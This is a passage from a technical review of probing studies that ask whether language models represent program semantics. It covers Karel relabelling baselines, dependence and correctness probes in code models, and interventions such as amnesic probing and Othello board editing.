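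The results for the separate features support the same conclusion. The adversarial rules make the robot's direction harder to follow, while both languages have exactly one operation that can change its position. When the output grids are hidden and programs have run for two operations, the linear probe is 25.4 points less accurate on direction under the adversarial rules than under the original ones, but only 3.6 points less accurate on position and 1.0 on obstacles.

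### The output grids still follow the old rules

The flip semantics avoids this problem, which makes its small drops more trustworthy. However, the output grids in the model's input follow the original rules, so a probe for the original states can copy the last state of a finished program from them, while a probe for the flipped states would have to reflect it first. This gives the original labels an advantage even if the model represents no intermediate states.

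If the advantage mattered, hiding the output grids should shrink the drop. The table shows the drop under the flip semantics for the state one step back, which depends only on operations the model has processed.

| Probe | Outputs shown, model's own program | Outputs hidden, random program |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| One hidden layer | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Two hidden layers | 1.7 | 0.1 |

With the outputs hidden, the drop almost disappears. Jin and Rinard explain the small differences by saying that the probe can infer the flipped state by reflection. But it can do this in both columns, so this doesn't explain why the differences are so much smaller in one than in the other. The programs also differ between the columns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the outputs. Running random programs with the output grids left in place would show which change is responsible.

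The linear probe's remaining 0.7-point gap may still be meaningful. It grows steadily with the model's ability to write correct programs (R² = 0.84), and for the direction feature it rises from about zero after one operation to 3.1 points after five. One would expect this pattern if the model represented the robot's direction and longer programs made the translation harder. However, 0.7 points is a very small effect on which to base a claim about meaning.

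### A causal account of the experiment

In a companion paper, Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, work out what a comparison of this kind can establish. They begin with a structural causal model, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities influence which. For the Karel data it looks like this:

```
starting grid --> state 1 --> state 2 --> ... --> final grid
                     ^           ^                    ^
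                     |           |                    |
                operation 1  operation 2        last operation
```

The states between the starting and final grids are latent variables, which influence the text without appearing in it. Inferring them would help a model predict operations. For example, a model that represented the robot as one square away from its final position and facing it could predict that the last operation would be `move`. The question is whether the model has learned to represent these states.

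Jin and Rinard then extend the diagram to the whole probing experiment. The rules of the language affect a probe's accuracy in three ways: they shape the model's training text, determine the probe's training labels, and determine its test labels. Only the first effect involves the model. Isolating it would require changing the rules behind the model's training text while keeping the probe's labels the same.

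Let A(R, S) be the accuracy of a probe when the model has trained on text produced by rules R and the probe trains and is tested on labels from rules S. If M stands for the original rules and M′ for the alternative ones, the effect of the model's training is

A(M, M) − A(M′, M)

Jin and Rinard call this the necessary indirect effect. The second term requires a second language model, trained from scratch on programs that follow M′, which would be far too expensive for large models. The relabelling experiment instead measures

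A(M, M) − A(M, M′)

This needs only one language model and two probes. But it changes the labels, and the new ones may be harder or easier.

### When a baseline is valid

*Latent Causal Probing* gives two conditions under which the cheap comparison can stand in for the expensive one. M′ is a valid baseline for M if

1. A(M′, M′) ≥ A(M, M)
2. A(M, M′) ≥ A(M′, M)

The first condition requires the alternative rules to be at least as easy to probe as the original ones when each set is probed in a model trained on that set. The second requires the same when each set is probed in a model trained on the other set.

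If both conditions hold and the measured drop is positive, then training on the original rules makes a positive difference to the probe's accuracy. The proof takes one line for each condition. Because A(M, M′) is at least as large as A(M′, M), subtracting it leaves no more than the true effect:

A(M, M) − A(M′, M) ≥ A(M, M) − A(M, M′) > 0

The first condition gives the same result with the roles of the two sets of rules reversed:

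A(M′, M′) − A(M, M′) ≥ A(M, M) − A(M, M′) > 0

Translation can make the measured drop smaller but cannot create one, so the drop is a lower bound on the effect of the model's training, whichever set of rules one treats as the original.

The conditions are meant to exclude drops caused by harder labels. The following numbers are invented. In the first case, the model represents program states. In the second, it keeps only a record of the text, so its training makes no difference and only the labels matter.

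| Model trained on | Probe's labels | Model represents states | Model keeps a record, M′ is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | M | 80 | 80 |
| M | M′ | 70 | 70 |
| M′ | M | 65 | 80 |
| M′ | M′ | 80 | 70 |

The measured drop is 10 points in both cases, but the true effect is 15 points in the first and zero in the second. Both conditions hold in the first case and fail in the second. A researcher who had only trained a model on M would see just the first two rows and could not tell the cases apart.

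Checking the conditions directly would require the second model that the method is meant to avoid, so the argument for them has to come from the design of the language. The simplest argument is symmetry. If M′ only permutes the meanings, so that every meaning still belongs to exactly one operation, a randomly generated language under M′ is the original language with some words renamed. A model should learn it equally well, so the first condition should hold with the two sides roughly equal. If M′ swaps the meanings of just two operations, the same reasoning applies to the second condition, because swapping them again restores the original language.

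### Why the earlier baselines fail

Jin and Rinard acknowledge in an appendix to *Latent Causal Probing* that their earlier work did not use valid baselines. The problem began with *Evidence of Meaning* (2023), the first version of the study, which contains only the adversarial reassignment. That reassignment is not a permutation, because `putMarker` and `move` both mean "turn left", `pickMarker` and `turnLeft` both mean "turn right", and no operation handles markers. A model trained on this language would face a different task with more turns to track, so no symmetry supports either condition.

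In *Evidence of Meaning*, the reassigned semantics were designed to differ as much as possible from the original in the robot's direction, the only feature that the linear probe predicted. The paper reasoned that a harder translation from the original state would produce a clearer drop, and that lower scores on any reassignment were enough to reject the syntactic record hypothesis. This would follow if all reassignments were equally easy to compute from a record. But a search for rules that make the direction hard to translate can also find rules that make it hard to compute from the record. When the probe in that version of the paper was used to predict past directions, it scored barely above chance on the adversarial labels. Jin and Rinard took this as a sign that the model represents the original states directly, although a linear probe would also have difficulty adding up so many turns.

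The new paper's main baseline is a permutation of three operations. The adversarial semantics almost contains one, since it replaces `turnRight` with a move, `turnLeft` with a right turn and `move` with a left turn. Keeping those three changes and leaving the marker operations alone would give a language with two turning operations and one moving operation, like the original. The baseline's second condition also seems to be met, because reversing the cycle is equivalent to running it in mirror-image grids, and a random grid is as likely as its mirror image.

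Jin and Rinard also tried swapping just two meanings. Swapping left and right turns, as in the flip semantics, gave a corrected score near zero, while swapping `move` with the left turn gave results similar to those of the main baseline. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which valid baseline one chooses. The near-zero score for the left-right swap does not mean that the model has learned nothing, since a model trained on the mirrored language would have represented mirrored states, from which a probe could easily recover the original ones. The score is also no evidence against the syntactic record hypothesis, because the swap changes too little to distinguish a model that represents states from one that keeps a syntactic record.

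### States that the training data leave open

Jin and Rinard also use the causal model to distinguish bound latent states from free ones. A latent state is bound if every set of rules that fits the training data gives it the same value, and free otherwise. Suppose the training data consisted of a single program containing `putMarker` and then `turnRight`. The standard rules would fit, but so would rules under which `putMarker` sends the robot to a random square and `turnRight` brings it back, puts down the marker and turns it right. The state between the two commands is free because the two sets of rules put the robot in different places.

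The training data include no very short programs, so they also may not determine a program's early states. Under sufficiently strange rules, the robot could stand still for the first few operations of every program, then catch up and still match the data. (The paper gives the program lengths as six to ten operations in one place and five to nine in another.) A model that represents the ordinary state after two operations has therefore gone beyond what its data strictly imply.

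A probe can train on either kind of state and be tested on either kind, which gives four measurements:

| Probe trained on | Tested on bound states | Tested on free states |
|---|---|---|
| Bound states | Deductive knowledge | Inductive bias |
| Free states | Deductive bias | Inductive knowledge |

The two measurements of knowledge show how much information a probe can extract about one kind of state. The measurement of inductive bias is the strictest in one respect, because the probe sees no free states during training. If the probe can still predict them, the model must represent both kinds of state similarly enough for rules learned from one to apply to the other. The probe could also carry over rules of its own, so these measurements need a baseline too.

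Correcting for the baseline can reverse the order of the results. With one hidden layer, the raw scores are about 48 percent for deductive knowledge and 52 percent for inductive knowledge, but subtracting the baseline leaves about 12 and 4 percent. Judging by the raw scores, the model seems to represent free states slightly better than bound ones. After the correction, most of the success on free states appears to be possible under different rules too, and the model's training appears to contribute about three times as much for bound states.

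The corrected scores compare the model with one that has learned a different but related language. That second model could also help a probe find the original states, so the scores don't measure the share of the state that the first model represents. A low corrected score for free states may mean that the model represents them poorly, or that they are easier to translate. Short programs are easier to translate because they have fewer operations on which the two sets of rules can differ. With the flip semantics in their other 2024 paper, Jin and Rinard found almost no gap after one operation and a growing gap up to five, which they attribute to the close relationship between the two languages.

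### What survives of the first conclusion

Jin and Rinard conclude in the first 2024 paper that a statistically significant part of the measured semantic content cannot be explained by what the probe learned. The paper's adversarial results are not enough to establish this, because harder labels could account for much of the drop. The flip results are more convincing in principle, but they are small and nearly vanish when the model has no access to the output grids.

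*Latent Causal Probing* does support the conclusion, since its corrected scores remain positive under a baseline designed to be valid. The original language's states are easier to recover from the model's hidden states than the states of a comparable language the model was not trained on. This contradicts the strict form of the syntactic record hypothesis, under which the model's training should make no difference. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim that the model represents most of what the large probes can recover. For example, three quarters of the raw score on deductive knowledge remains when the rules change.

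The paper's method is also hard to use outside artificial languages because it requires knowing how the training text would have looked if the underlying rules had been different. Jin and Rinard note that this can be difficult even to define for properties such as parts of speech, since nobody knows what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb. For a real programming language, one could swap two operators in the interpreter, but if `+` meant subtraction, programmers would have written different programs, so the existing ones would no longer be typical of the language.

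### Independent tests

No other group appears to have repeated the relabelling experiment. *Future Token Prediction* (2024) trained new models on the Karel task with a million programs, but it evaluated them by counting unique and correct programs, which does not help settle the dispute about probes.

Research on larger models has changed the rules in the prompt instead of in the probe's labels. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gives models a formal semantics and asks them to predict a program's execution trace using only those rules. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses two semantic shifts from an earlier benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, called KeywordSwap and KeywordObf, to test whether models follow the stated rules or what they absorbed in pre-training. Keeping to the familiar meanings would show that a model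 had learned them in some form, but not whether its hidden states contain program states or a record that later layers interpret. Other researchers avoid the relabelling problem by editing hidden states. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) did this in *World Modeling in Transformers* with a model trained on taxi routes.

Jin and Rinard do not report a simpler control in either version of the first study. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose that a network has learned a representation of the world only if a function of the same simple type as the probe could not have computed it directly from the network's input. For Karel, one could train the two-layer probe on the same 100,000 traces, giving it the starting grids and the list of operations as plain numbers instead of the language model's hidden states. If it scored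 about 82, the language model would have contributed nothing that the probe needed. If it scored far lower, the syntactic record hypothesis would be less plausible, unless the hidden states store the same record in a form the probe can use more easily.

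## What can probes read about program behaviour in pretrained models of ordinary code?

Run-time behaviour is harder to probe in ordinary code than in Jin and Rinard's Karel programs. Take this fragment:

```
total = 0
for n in items:
    if n > 2:
        total += n
```

If `items` is [1, 5, 3], the last line runs twice, and `total` becomes 5 and then 8. If `items` is [1, 2], the last line never runs. A researcher probing for the value of `total` on the last line therefore has to choose an input and a pass through the loop. The possible values of `total` are also unlimited, so a probe with a fixed list of labels has to predict something coarser, such as whether `total` is even.

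Programmers also write about what their code does. A comment might say that the fragment adds up the items above 2, and documentation often shows a call with its result. A model trained on such text can learn which results go with which kinds of code without working through the steps. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) note in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* that developers now also train code models with signals based on execution traces. If the training text contains intermediate states, recovering one from a hidden state is weaker evidence that the model inferred it.

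Jin and Rinard's best control also can't be used on a pretrained model, because nobody could rewrite the model's training text as it would have been under different rules. This makes it much harder to test the syntactic record hypothesis, which is that the model only records the text and the probe runs the program.

### Static properties, run-time values and outcomes

Studies of ordinary code use "semantics" for properties that differ in what it takes to compute them:

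| Kind of property | Example for the fragment | How to get the label |
|---|---|---|
| Static property | `total += n` runs only if `n > 2` | Analyse the text, as a compiler does |
| Run-time value | `total` is 5 after the second pass over [1, 5, 3] | Run the program on that input and record its state |
| Outcome | The code passes its tests | Run the program and compare the results with the intended ones |

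A static property holds for every input. For example, an abstract interpretation that tracks only signs can establish that `total` is never negative without running the code. A run-time value belongs to one step of one execution. An outcome also depends on what the code was meant to do. The fragment is correct if the task was to add up the items above 2, but wrong if the task was to include the 2s.

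Evidence about one kind of property is weak evidence about the others. A model could represent which lines depend on which without representing any values, and it could recognise a typical bug without representing either.

### Which lines depend on which

*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests for static properties. Besides the AST, it uses three graphs that the program-analysis tool Joern builds without running the code. A control-dependence graph links a condition to the statements whose execution depends on it, a data-dependence graph links a line that sets a variable to the lines that may use that value, and a control-flow graph links each statement to those that may run next. In the fragment, `total += n` is control-dependent on `n > 2` and data-dependent on `total = 0`, and control passes from it back to the `for` line.

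The probe receives two pieces of code. It averages the hidden states within each piece, using weights that it learns, and passes the two resulting vectors to an MLP, which predicts whether the graph links them. Ma and colleagues trained such probes for CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5 on programs in Java and in C and C++. They also tested three larger models, the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama and a 770-million-parameter CodeT5+, on Java. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient,

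MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and TN count the linked and unlinked pairs that the probe gets right, FP counts the unlinked pairs it takes for linked, and FN the reverse. Guessing gives about 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. If linked and unlinked pairs are equally common and the probe errs equally often on both, an MCC of 0.6 corresponds to an accuracy of 80 percent, and 0.7 to 85 percent.

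For the AST, the probe predicts whether two nodes belong to the same small subtree, and its Matthews correlation coefficient exceeds 0.7 at various layers across the models. CodeBERT scores above 0.6 on both control and data dependence, although its training included no data-flow information. CodeT5 does best on both kinds of dependence, and GraphCodeBERT is slightly ahead on control flow. Across the models, scores are highest for control dependence and lowest for control flow. The larger models have no clear advantage.

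Ma and colleagues describe a control-flow graph as an approximate execution trace, and connect the low scores with language models' known difficulties in executing code. But the graph contains every path that any input could cause and does not show which one a particular input takes, so a model could recover it perfectly and still be unable to trace a program. The models do best on control dependence, but those scores also need careful interpretation because this is the "semantic" graph closest to syntax. In code without jumps such as `break`, a statement is control-dependent on the condition of the innermost `if` or loop around it, which the syntax tree already shows.

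Data dependence is harder to reduce to syntax. In this program, `print(x)` depends on both assignments, but without the `if` it would depend only on the second:

```
x = 1
if c:
    x = 2
print(x)
```

A probe that linked any two lines sharing a variable would often be right. Ma and colleagues compare each layer with the model's initial token vectors, which should expose some of this matching, but they do not report results for an untrained model or a control task. Their probe also has enough capacity to do part of the analysis itself. Static dependences can be decoded from these models, but the scores do not establish how much of the analysis the models have already done.

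Yin and colleagues could predict node types best from the earliest layers, which may be because the task relies on recognising tokens. Results from one of Ma and colleagues' syntax tasks fit this explanation. The task labels each token by the construct around it, so an opening parenthesis gets one label in a condition and another in a call, and scores generally rise with depth, including in the decoders. However, the subtree task also requires context, and it works best in layers 2 to 4 of the smaller models and layers 4 and 5 of the larger ones, so dependence on context can't be all that determines the best layer.

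Ma and colleagues also count attention heads that give significantly more weight to dependent tokens than to others. In CodeBERT, 65 of 144 heads do so for control dependence in Java, and 133 do for data dependence. In the decoders, no heads do so for control dependence, but hundreds do for data dependence. With more than 10,000 inputs for each of the smaller models, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the counts don't show how strongly attention follows the dependences.

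### What kind of problem a program solves

Probes have also been trained to predict a program's purpose. For *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) collected 7,735 solutions to 961 competitive-programming problems in 11 languages. They averaged the hidden states over each solution and trained a linear probe to predict the problem's topic tags. In CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the F1 score is highest at or slightly beyond the middle of the network. In StarEncoder, an encoder with 145 million parameters, the scores are lower and vary less between layers. A program's language, by contrast, is almost perfectly predictable at nearly every layer.

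A tag is not a run-time value or an outcome, since a wrong solution to a graph problem gets the same tag as a correct one. A compiler doesn't compute it either. The probe may rely on telltale names and library calls, and Diera and colleagues report no control for this. They used the probe only to choose a layer for other experiments.

Their second measurement, which is more informative, is the average similarity of two solutions to the same problem in different languages minus the average similarity of solutions to different problems. The subtraction matters because the hidden states of code models are similar whatever the code does. For random pairs of programs, the average cosine similarity (which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones) never falls below 0.74 in CodeLlama or 0.94 in StarEncoder. After subtracting the mean vector and restricting the programs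 to similar lengths, Diera and colleagues still find a positive difference, largest in the middle and later layers. This agrees with the "concept layers" of Yin and colleagues. Part of the difference could come from shared text, because solutions to one problem often contain the same constants and print the same words in every language.

### Choosing the correct program

More recent work probes for outcomes such as correctness, probably because a probe that could identify correct code without running it would be useful. However, such a probe can succeed by detecting that a task is easy rather than that the program is correct. Silva and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Di Cicco in which a linear probe could predict whether the code would be correct before the model had written any of it.

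Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* by comparing programs for the same task, so the task's difficulty doesn't help the probe choose between them. The probe picks one of four candidates, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. They test four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and Mistral) on two benchmarks of Python tasks, HumanEval and BigCodeBench.

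The probe is a single direction in the hidden-state space. In its more successful version, it is the difference between two averages,

v = mean hidden state of correct programs − mean hidden state of incorrect programs

and a program's score is the length of its hidden state's projection onto v, counted as negative if it points the other way. This leaves little room for the probe to run programs itself.

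The direction picks the correct candidate 56.7 percent of the time on BigCodeBench and 52.8 percent on HumanEval, averaged over models, prompts and ways of reading the hidden states. Accuracy varies widely around these averages. With a plain prompt, averaging over all the program's tokens gives 71 to 77 percent on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token gives 48 to 54 percent. On HumanEval, the last token does better, with 65 to 75 percent against 50 to 64 percent for the average over tokens. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the direction's quality depends on the experimental set-up as well as on the model.

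The programs used to find the direction matter too, more than anything else on BigCodeBench but less than the set-up or the model on HumanEval:

| Programs used to find the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark, reference solutions and failed attempts | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| MBPP+, another Python benchmark | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Synthetic tasks | 21.5 | 42.6 |
| Same benchmark, reference solutions and copies with one fault | 19.6 | 47.6 |

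The last row comes from an attempt to isolate correctness. In the ordinary pairs, a reference solution and a failed attempt by a language model may also differ in algorithm, length and variable names. Ribeiro and colleagues instead made small edits to reference solutions, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b` or deleting a statement, and kept the edited programs that failed the tests. Directions found from these pairs separate new pairs of the same type well, with scores of 83.3 percent on BigCodeBench and 71.6 percent on HumanEval. But they do worse than guessing on BigCodeBench's own candidates, and using the benchmark's tasks to choose the layer raises the score only to 32.9 percent.

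Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognising a damaged copy of a program is different from judging an independent attempt. A damaged copy may look odd at only one point, for example where a function returns `None` for no reason, while a model's failed attempt usually reads naturally throughout. The researchers acknowledge that some of the faults they introduced may be unrealistic.

The result also casts doubt on the 56.7 percent. Every ordinary pair compares a reference solution with a model's attempt, so the direction could partly capture what BigCodeBench's reference solutions look like. In the one-fault pairs, both programs come from the reference solution, so this cue is missing, and most of the success on BigCodeBench disappears. On HumanEval the drop is only about 5 points, so the signal there seems to depend less on such cues. Finding the direction from correct and incorrect attempts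 by the same model could test this explanation.

### Following a program through an agent's edits

Silva and colleagues study coding agents, language models that read files, edit code and run tests in a repository over many steps. They ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2 on 1,231 tasks from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and obtained 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps. After every edit, they checked the program and applied the resulting labels to all the tokens the model wrote until the next edit. A linear probe predicted these labels from the hidden states at one of five layers. They kept all runs on the same task in the same data split, so the probe could not benefit from memorising tasks.

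The table gives the AUC at the best layer. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random token with the property higher than a random token without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Property of the current program | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It parses or compiles | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| It passes the benchmark's tests | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
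| It fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| It fails a test that passed at the start | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

With randomly permuted labels, the AUC drops to between 0.500 and 0.507. Silva and colleagues take this to confirm that the signal comes from the hidden states and not from the probe. But a test with shuffled labels cannot rule out that the probe relied on shortcuts.

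One shortcut for a probe is to detect only whether the agent has edited the program yet. Before the first edit, the program always fails the benchmark's tests, because the agent's task is to fix it, and by definition it has neither improved nor got worse. Suppose that half of the tokens come before the first edit and that half of the later ones belong to correct programs. A probe using this shortcut would then reach an AUC of 0.83 without any information about whether the edit was right. These proportions are invented, and the real ones will differ. But a baseline that uses only the number of edits so far would be easy to add, and without it one can't tell how much of the 0.83 for Qwen reflects information about correctness.

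The outcome may also appear in the text. Agents run tests and comment on the results, so a hidden state may reflect a printed line such as "12 passed". Reading that line is useful to an agent but doesn't require working out what the program does. Neither shortcut is specific to a benchmark, so both could still work in Silva and colleagues' transfer test, where probes trained on one benchmark predict full correctness on the other with an AUC of about 0.65 to 0.78.

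The middle layers add some information about whether a program passes its tests, since probes on the first layer reach an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.66. For compiling, a probe on the first layer does nearly as well as one on the best layer on SWE-bench Pro (0.76 against 0.78 for Laguna), and the probes do not transfer. SWE-bench Pro contains several programming languages, so if programs compile more often in some of them, a probe could get most of its score by recognising the language.

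Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the label the program will have several steps later. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC for predicting full correctness with Laguna falls from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 for the program 25 steps later. On SWE-bench Pro, it falls from 0.82 to 0.65. They call this range of about 25 steps a latent programming horizon and conclude that the agents represent programs they have not yet written.

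However, the median run contains only two edits, so the program is often unchanged a few steps later. The same problem affected the Karel experiments. The AUCs of 0.52 and 0.60 that remain at 50 steps may reflect how hard the task is. Scoring the probe only on cases where the label changes between the current step and the later one would be more convincing, because a probe that tracked only the current program would then do worse than guessing.

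### Who does the computing?

None of these four studies trains a probe to predict the value of a variable at a particular step, so they don't show whether pretrained models represent program states in the sense of the Karel experiments.

| Study | What the probe predicts | Models | Comparisons for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Static dependences, syntax | Seven, up to 15 billion parameters | Initial token vectors |
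| Diera and colleagues | Topic tags | CodeLlama-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, StarEncoder | None reported |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Outcome | Four with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Candidates for the same task, one-fault pairs |
| Silva and colleagues | Outcome, whether the code compiles | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Laguna-XS.2 | Permuted labels, transfer between benchmarks |

No comparison in the table was designed to exclude the syntactic record hypothesis, but it is more plausible for some studies than for others. A linear probe on a single vector could hardly compute the results of a repository's test suite from a record of the syntax, so shortcuts are the more serious concern for outcomes. The hypothesis is more plausible for Ma and colleagues' MLP, which could match variable names and work out nesting from a record of the text.

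Another way to avoid the hypothesis is to test models without a trained probe, so that no second learner could have supplied the answer. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023) does this, unlike earlier work with linear classifiers, by using a restricted setting that exploits the precise, formal nature of code. It concludes that the models learn semantics beyond the frequency and co-occurrence of tokens. This is a much weaker claim than that they represent program states. For example, a model could learn that `a < b` and `b > a` are interchangeable without representing the value of either variable. The conclusion is therefore compatible with Troshin and Chirkova's finding that code models are barely better than token counts at distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones.

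Probing for run-time values would not require retraining the model. One could put `items = [1, 5, 3]` before the fragment and `assert total ==` after it, and generate thousands of variants with different numbers. The final value, 8, would be a poor target because the model has to predict it as the next token. The intermediate value would be a better target, but the numbers would have to be chosen so that it never appeared in the text. Here it is 5, which is also an item in the list. Training the same probe on the tokens alone would show how much of the tracing the probe can do without the model.

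## Do models use the structure that probes find?

*AST-Probe* and Jin and Rinard's experiments don't show whether a model's later layers use what the probes find, because neither edits the hidden states to see whether the output changes. Researchers have run this test on models of English and of a board game, and more recently on code models.

### Information that a task does not need

One way to test whether probes find properties that a model doesn't use is to train the model on a task in which a property cannot help. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version they kept only the 69,652 training pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. They then trained a probe to predict the tense of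 other sentences from the network's sentence vectors. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, but for one recurrent network the probe was right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent when the network had trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random initial vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent. They were still close, so the networks retained about as much information about tense when it was useless as when it might have been useful.

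The rules used to filter for tense agreed with the standard labels only 89 percent of the time, so Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial version without this problem. Its sentences were strings of the letters a and b, and one string followed from another if both began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a c at a random position after the first letter. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained one. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less information about the c.

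Code models have much larger hidden states than these networks, so they have plenty of room for information that doesn't affect their predictions. But a language model has to predict every kind of token, so few properties of code are as useless to it as tense was in this experiment. For example, the correct closing bracket depends on which brackets are still open. The experiment is a reason to test whether code models use the information that probes find, but it doesn't give us reason to expect that they ignore syntax.

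### Removing a property

If a model uses a property, removing it from the hidden states should make the model's predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT. They first trained a linear classifier to predict the property and then removed the directions on which it relied. For a single direction w of length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

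If h = (3, 4, 2) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then w · h = 5 and h′ = (0, 0, 2). The classifier now gets zero for every hidden state. A new classifier may still find the property in other directions, so they repeated both steps until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Removing hundreds of directions can lower accuracy whatever information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives accuracies in percent. Before any edit, BERT predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the words were visible in the input.

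| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
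| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The evidence for use is strongest for parts of speech, where removing the property lowers accuracy far more than removing random directions does. For grammatical relations, removing the property cut accuracy from 94 to 7 percent, but the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions left accuracy only 5 points higher. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses this property too, but such a small difference is weak support when almost nothing is left of the hidden state.

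Phrase boundaries are the closest of these properties to the constituents of an AST. A probe recovers them well, but removing them slightly improves word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. When they masked the words so that BERT had to predict them from context, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 percent. Whether BERT uses phrase boundaries therefore depends on the layer and on what it has to predict. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy barely correlated with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

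A second control checks whether the procedure removed other information along with the property. It gives the model the correct labels as extra input and retrains the model's prediction layer. Word prediction recovered completely when the removed property was the 12 parts of speech, but reached only 73.8 percent when it was grammatical relations, so removing those relations had also destroyed unrelated information.

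### Removing the syntactic subspace

*AST-Probe* already supplies directions to remove, because its matrix B projects hidden states onto a syntactic subspace of 128 dimensions. A test on CodeBERT could run as follows:

1. Take B for the fifth layer, where the probe works best, and adjust its rows so that they are exactly perpendicular and have length 1.
2. Replace the hidden state h of every token with h − BᵀBh, which is the part of h outside the subspace.
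3. Run the remaining seven layers on the edited hidden states and measure how well the model fills in masked tokens.
4. Repeat the last two steps with many random subspaces of 128 dimensions.

A random 128-dimensional subspace contains on average a sixth of a 768-dimensional hidden state's squared length. The syntactic subspace may contain much more. If so, removing it would change the hidden states more and probably do more damage, whatever information it encodes. A fair control would therefore also include random subspaces chosen so that removing them changes the hidden states as much as removing the syntactic subspace does.

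The type of token also matters. Some tokens depend heavily on the tree, such as a closing bracket far from its opening one. Others depend mostly on vocabulary, such as the name of a library function.

| Damage from removing the syntactic subspace | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| No greater than for random subspaces | No sign that later layers use this subspace |
| Greater, and similar for all tokens | Later layers use the subspace, but perhaps for something other than syntax |
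| Greater, mainly for tokens that depend on the tree | Later layers use the tree |

The second outcome is plausible because *AST-Probe* also predicts node labels, many of which follow from the token itself, so its subspace probably contains information about token identity. The first outcome would be inconclusive if the tree remained elsewhere in the hidden states. To check for this, one would train a new probe on the edited states. If its F1 were still well above the baselines, one would remove the new probe's subspace too.

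Even a clear result would show only that the model depends on something in the subspace. Replacing one structure with another is a more precise test, because the researcher can predict the new output exactly.

### Editing the board in Othello

The best-known experiment of this type concerns Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's input is only a list of the squares played, such as E3 or D6, without the board or the rules.

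The model's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01 percent of cases. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe was wrong at least 20.4 percent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 percent for a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with 25.4 percent for the random network. As with the Karel probes, the larger probe may have computed the board itself from a record of the moves.

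The next experiment largely removes that suspicion. Suppose that the probe reports a white disc on E6. Li and colleagues adjust the hidden state in small steps until the probe reports a black one:

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's prediction, B′ is the board with the altered square, L measures how far apart they are, and α sets the size of each step. The probe's weights stay fixed. Later layers also use the unedited hidden states of earlier moves, which partly undoes a single edit, so Li and colleagues repeat the edit in each of the last five layers.

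If the altered board has N legal moves, the model's N most probable moves should be exactly those. The error count is the number of illegal moves among them plus the number of legal moves missing. Judged by the altered board, the model's predictions average 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. For altered boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduces the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

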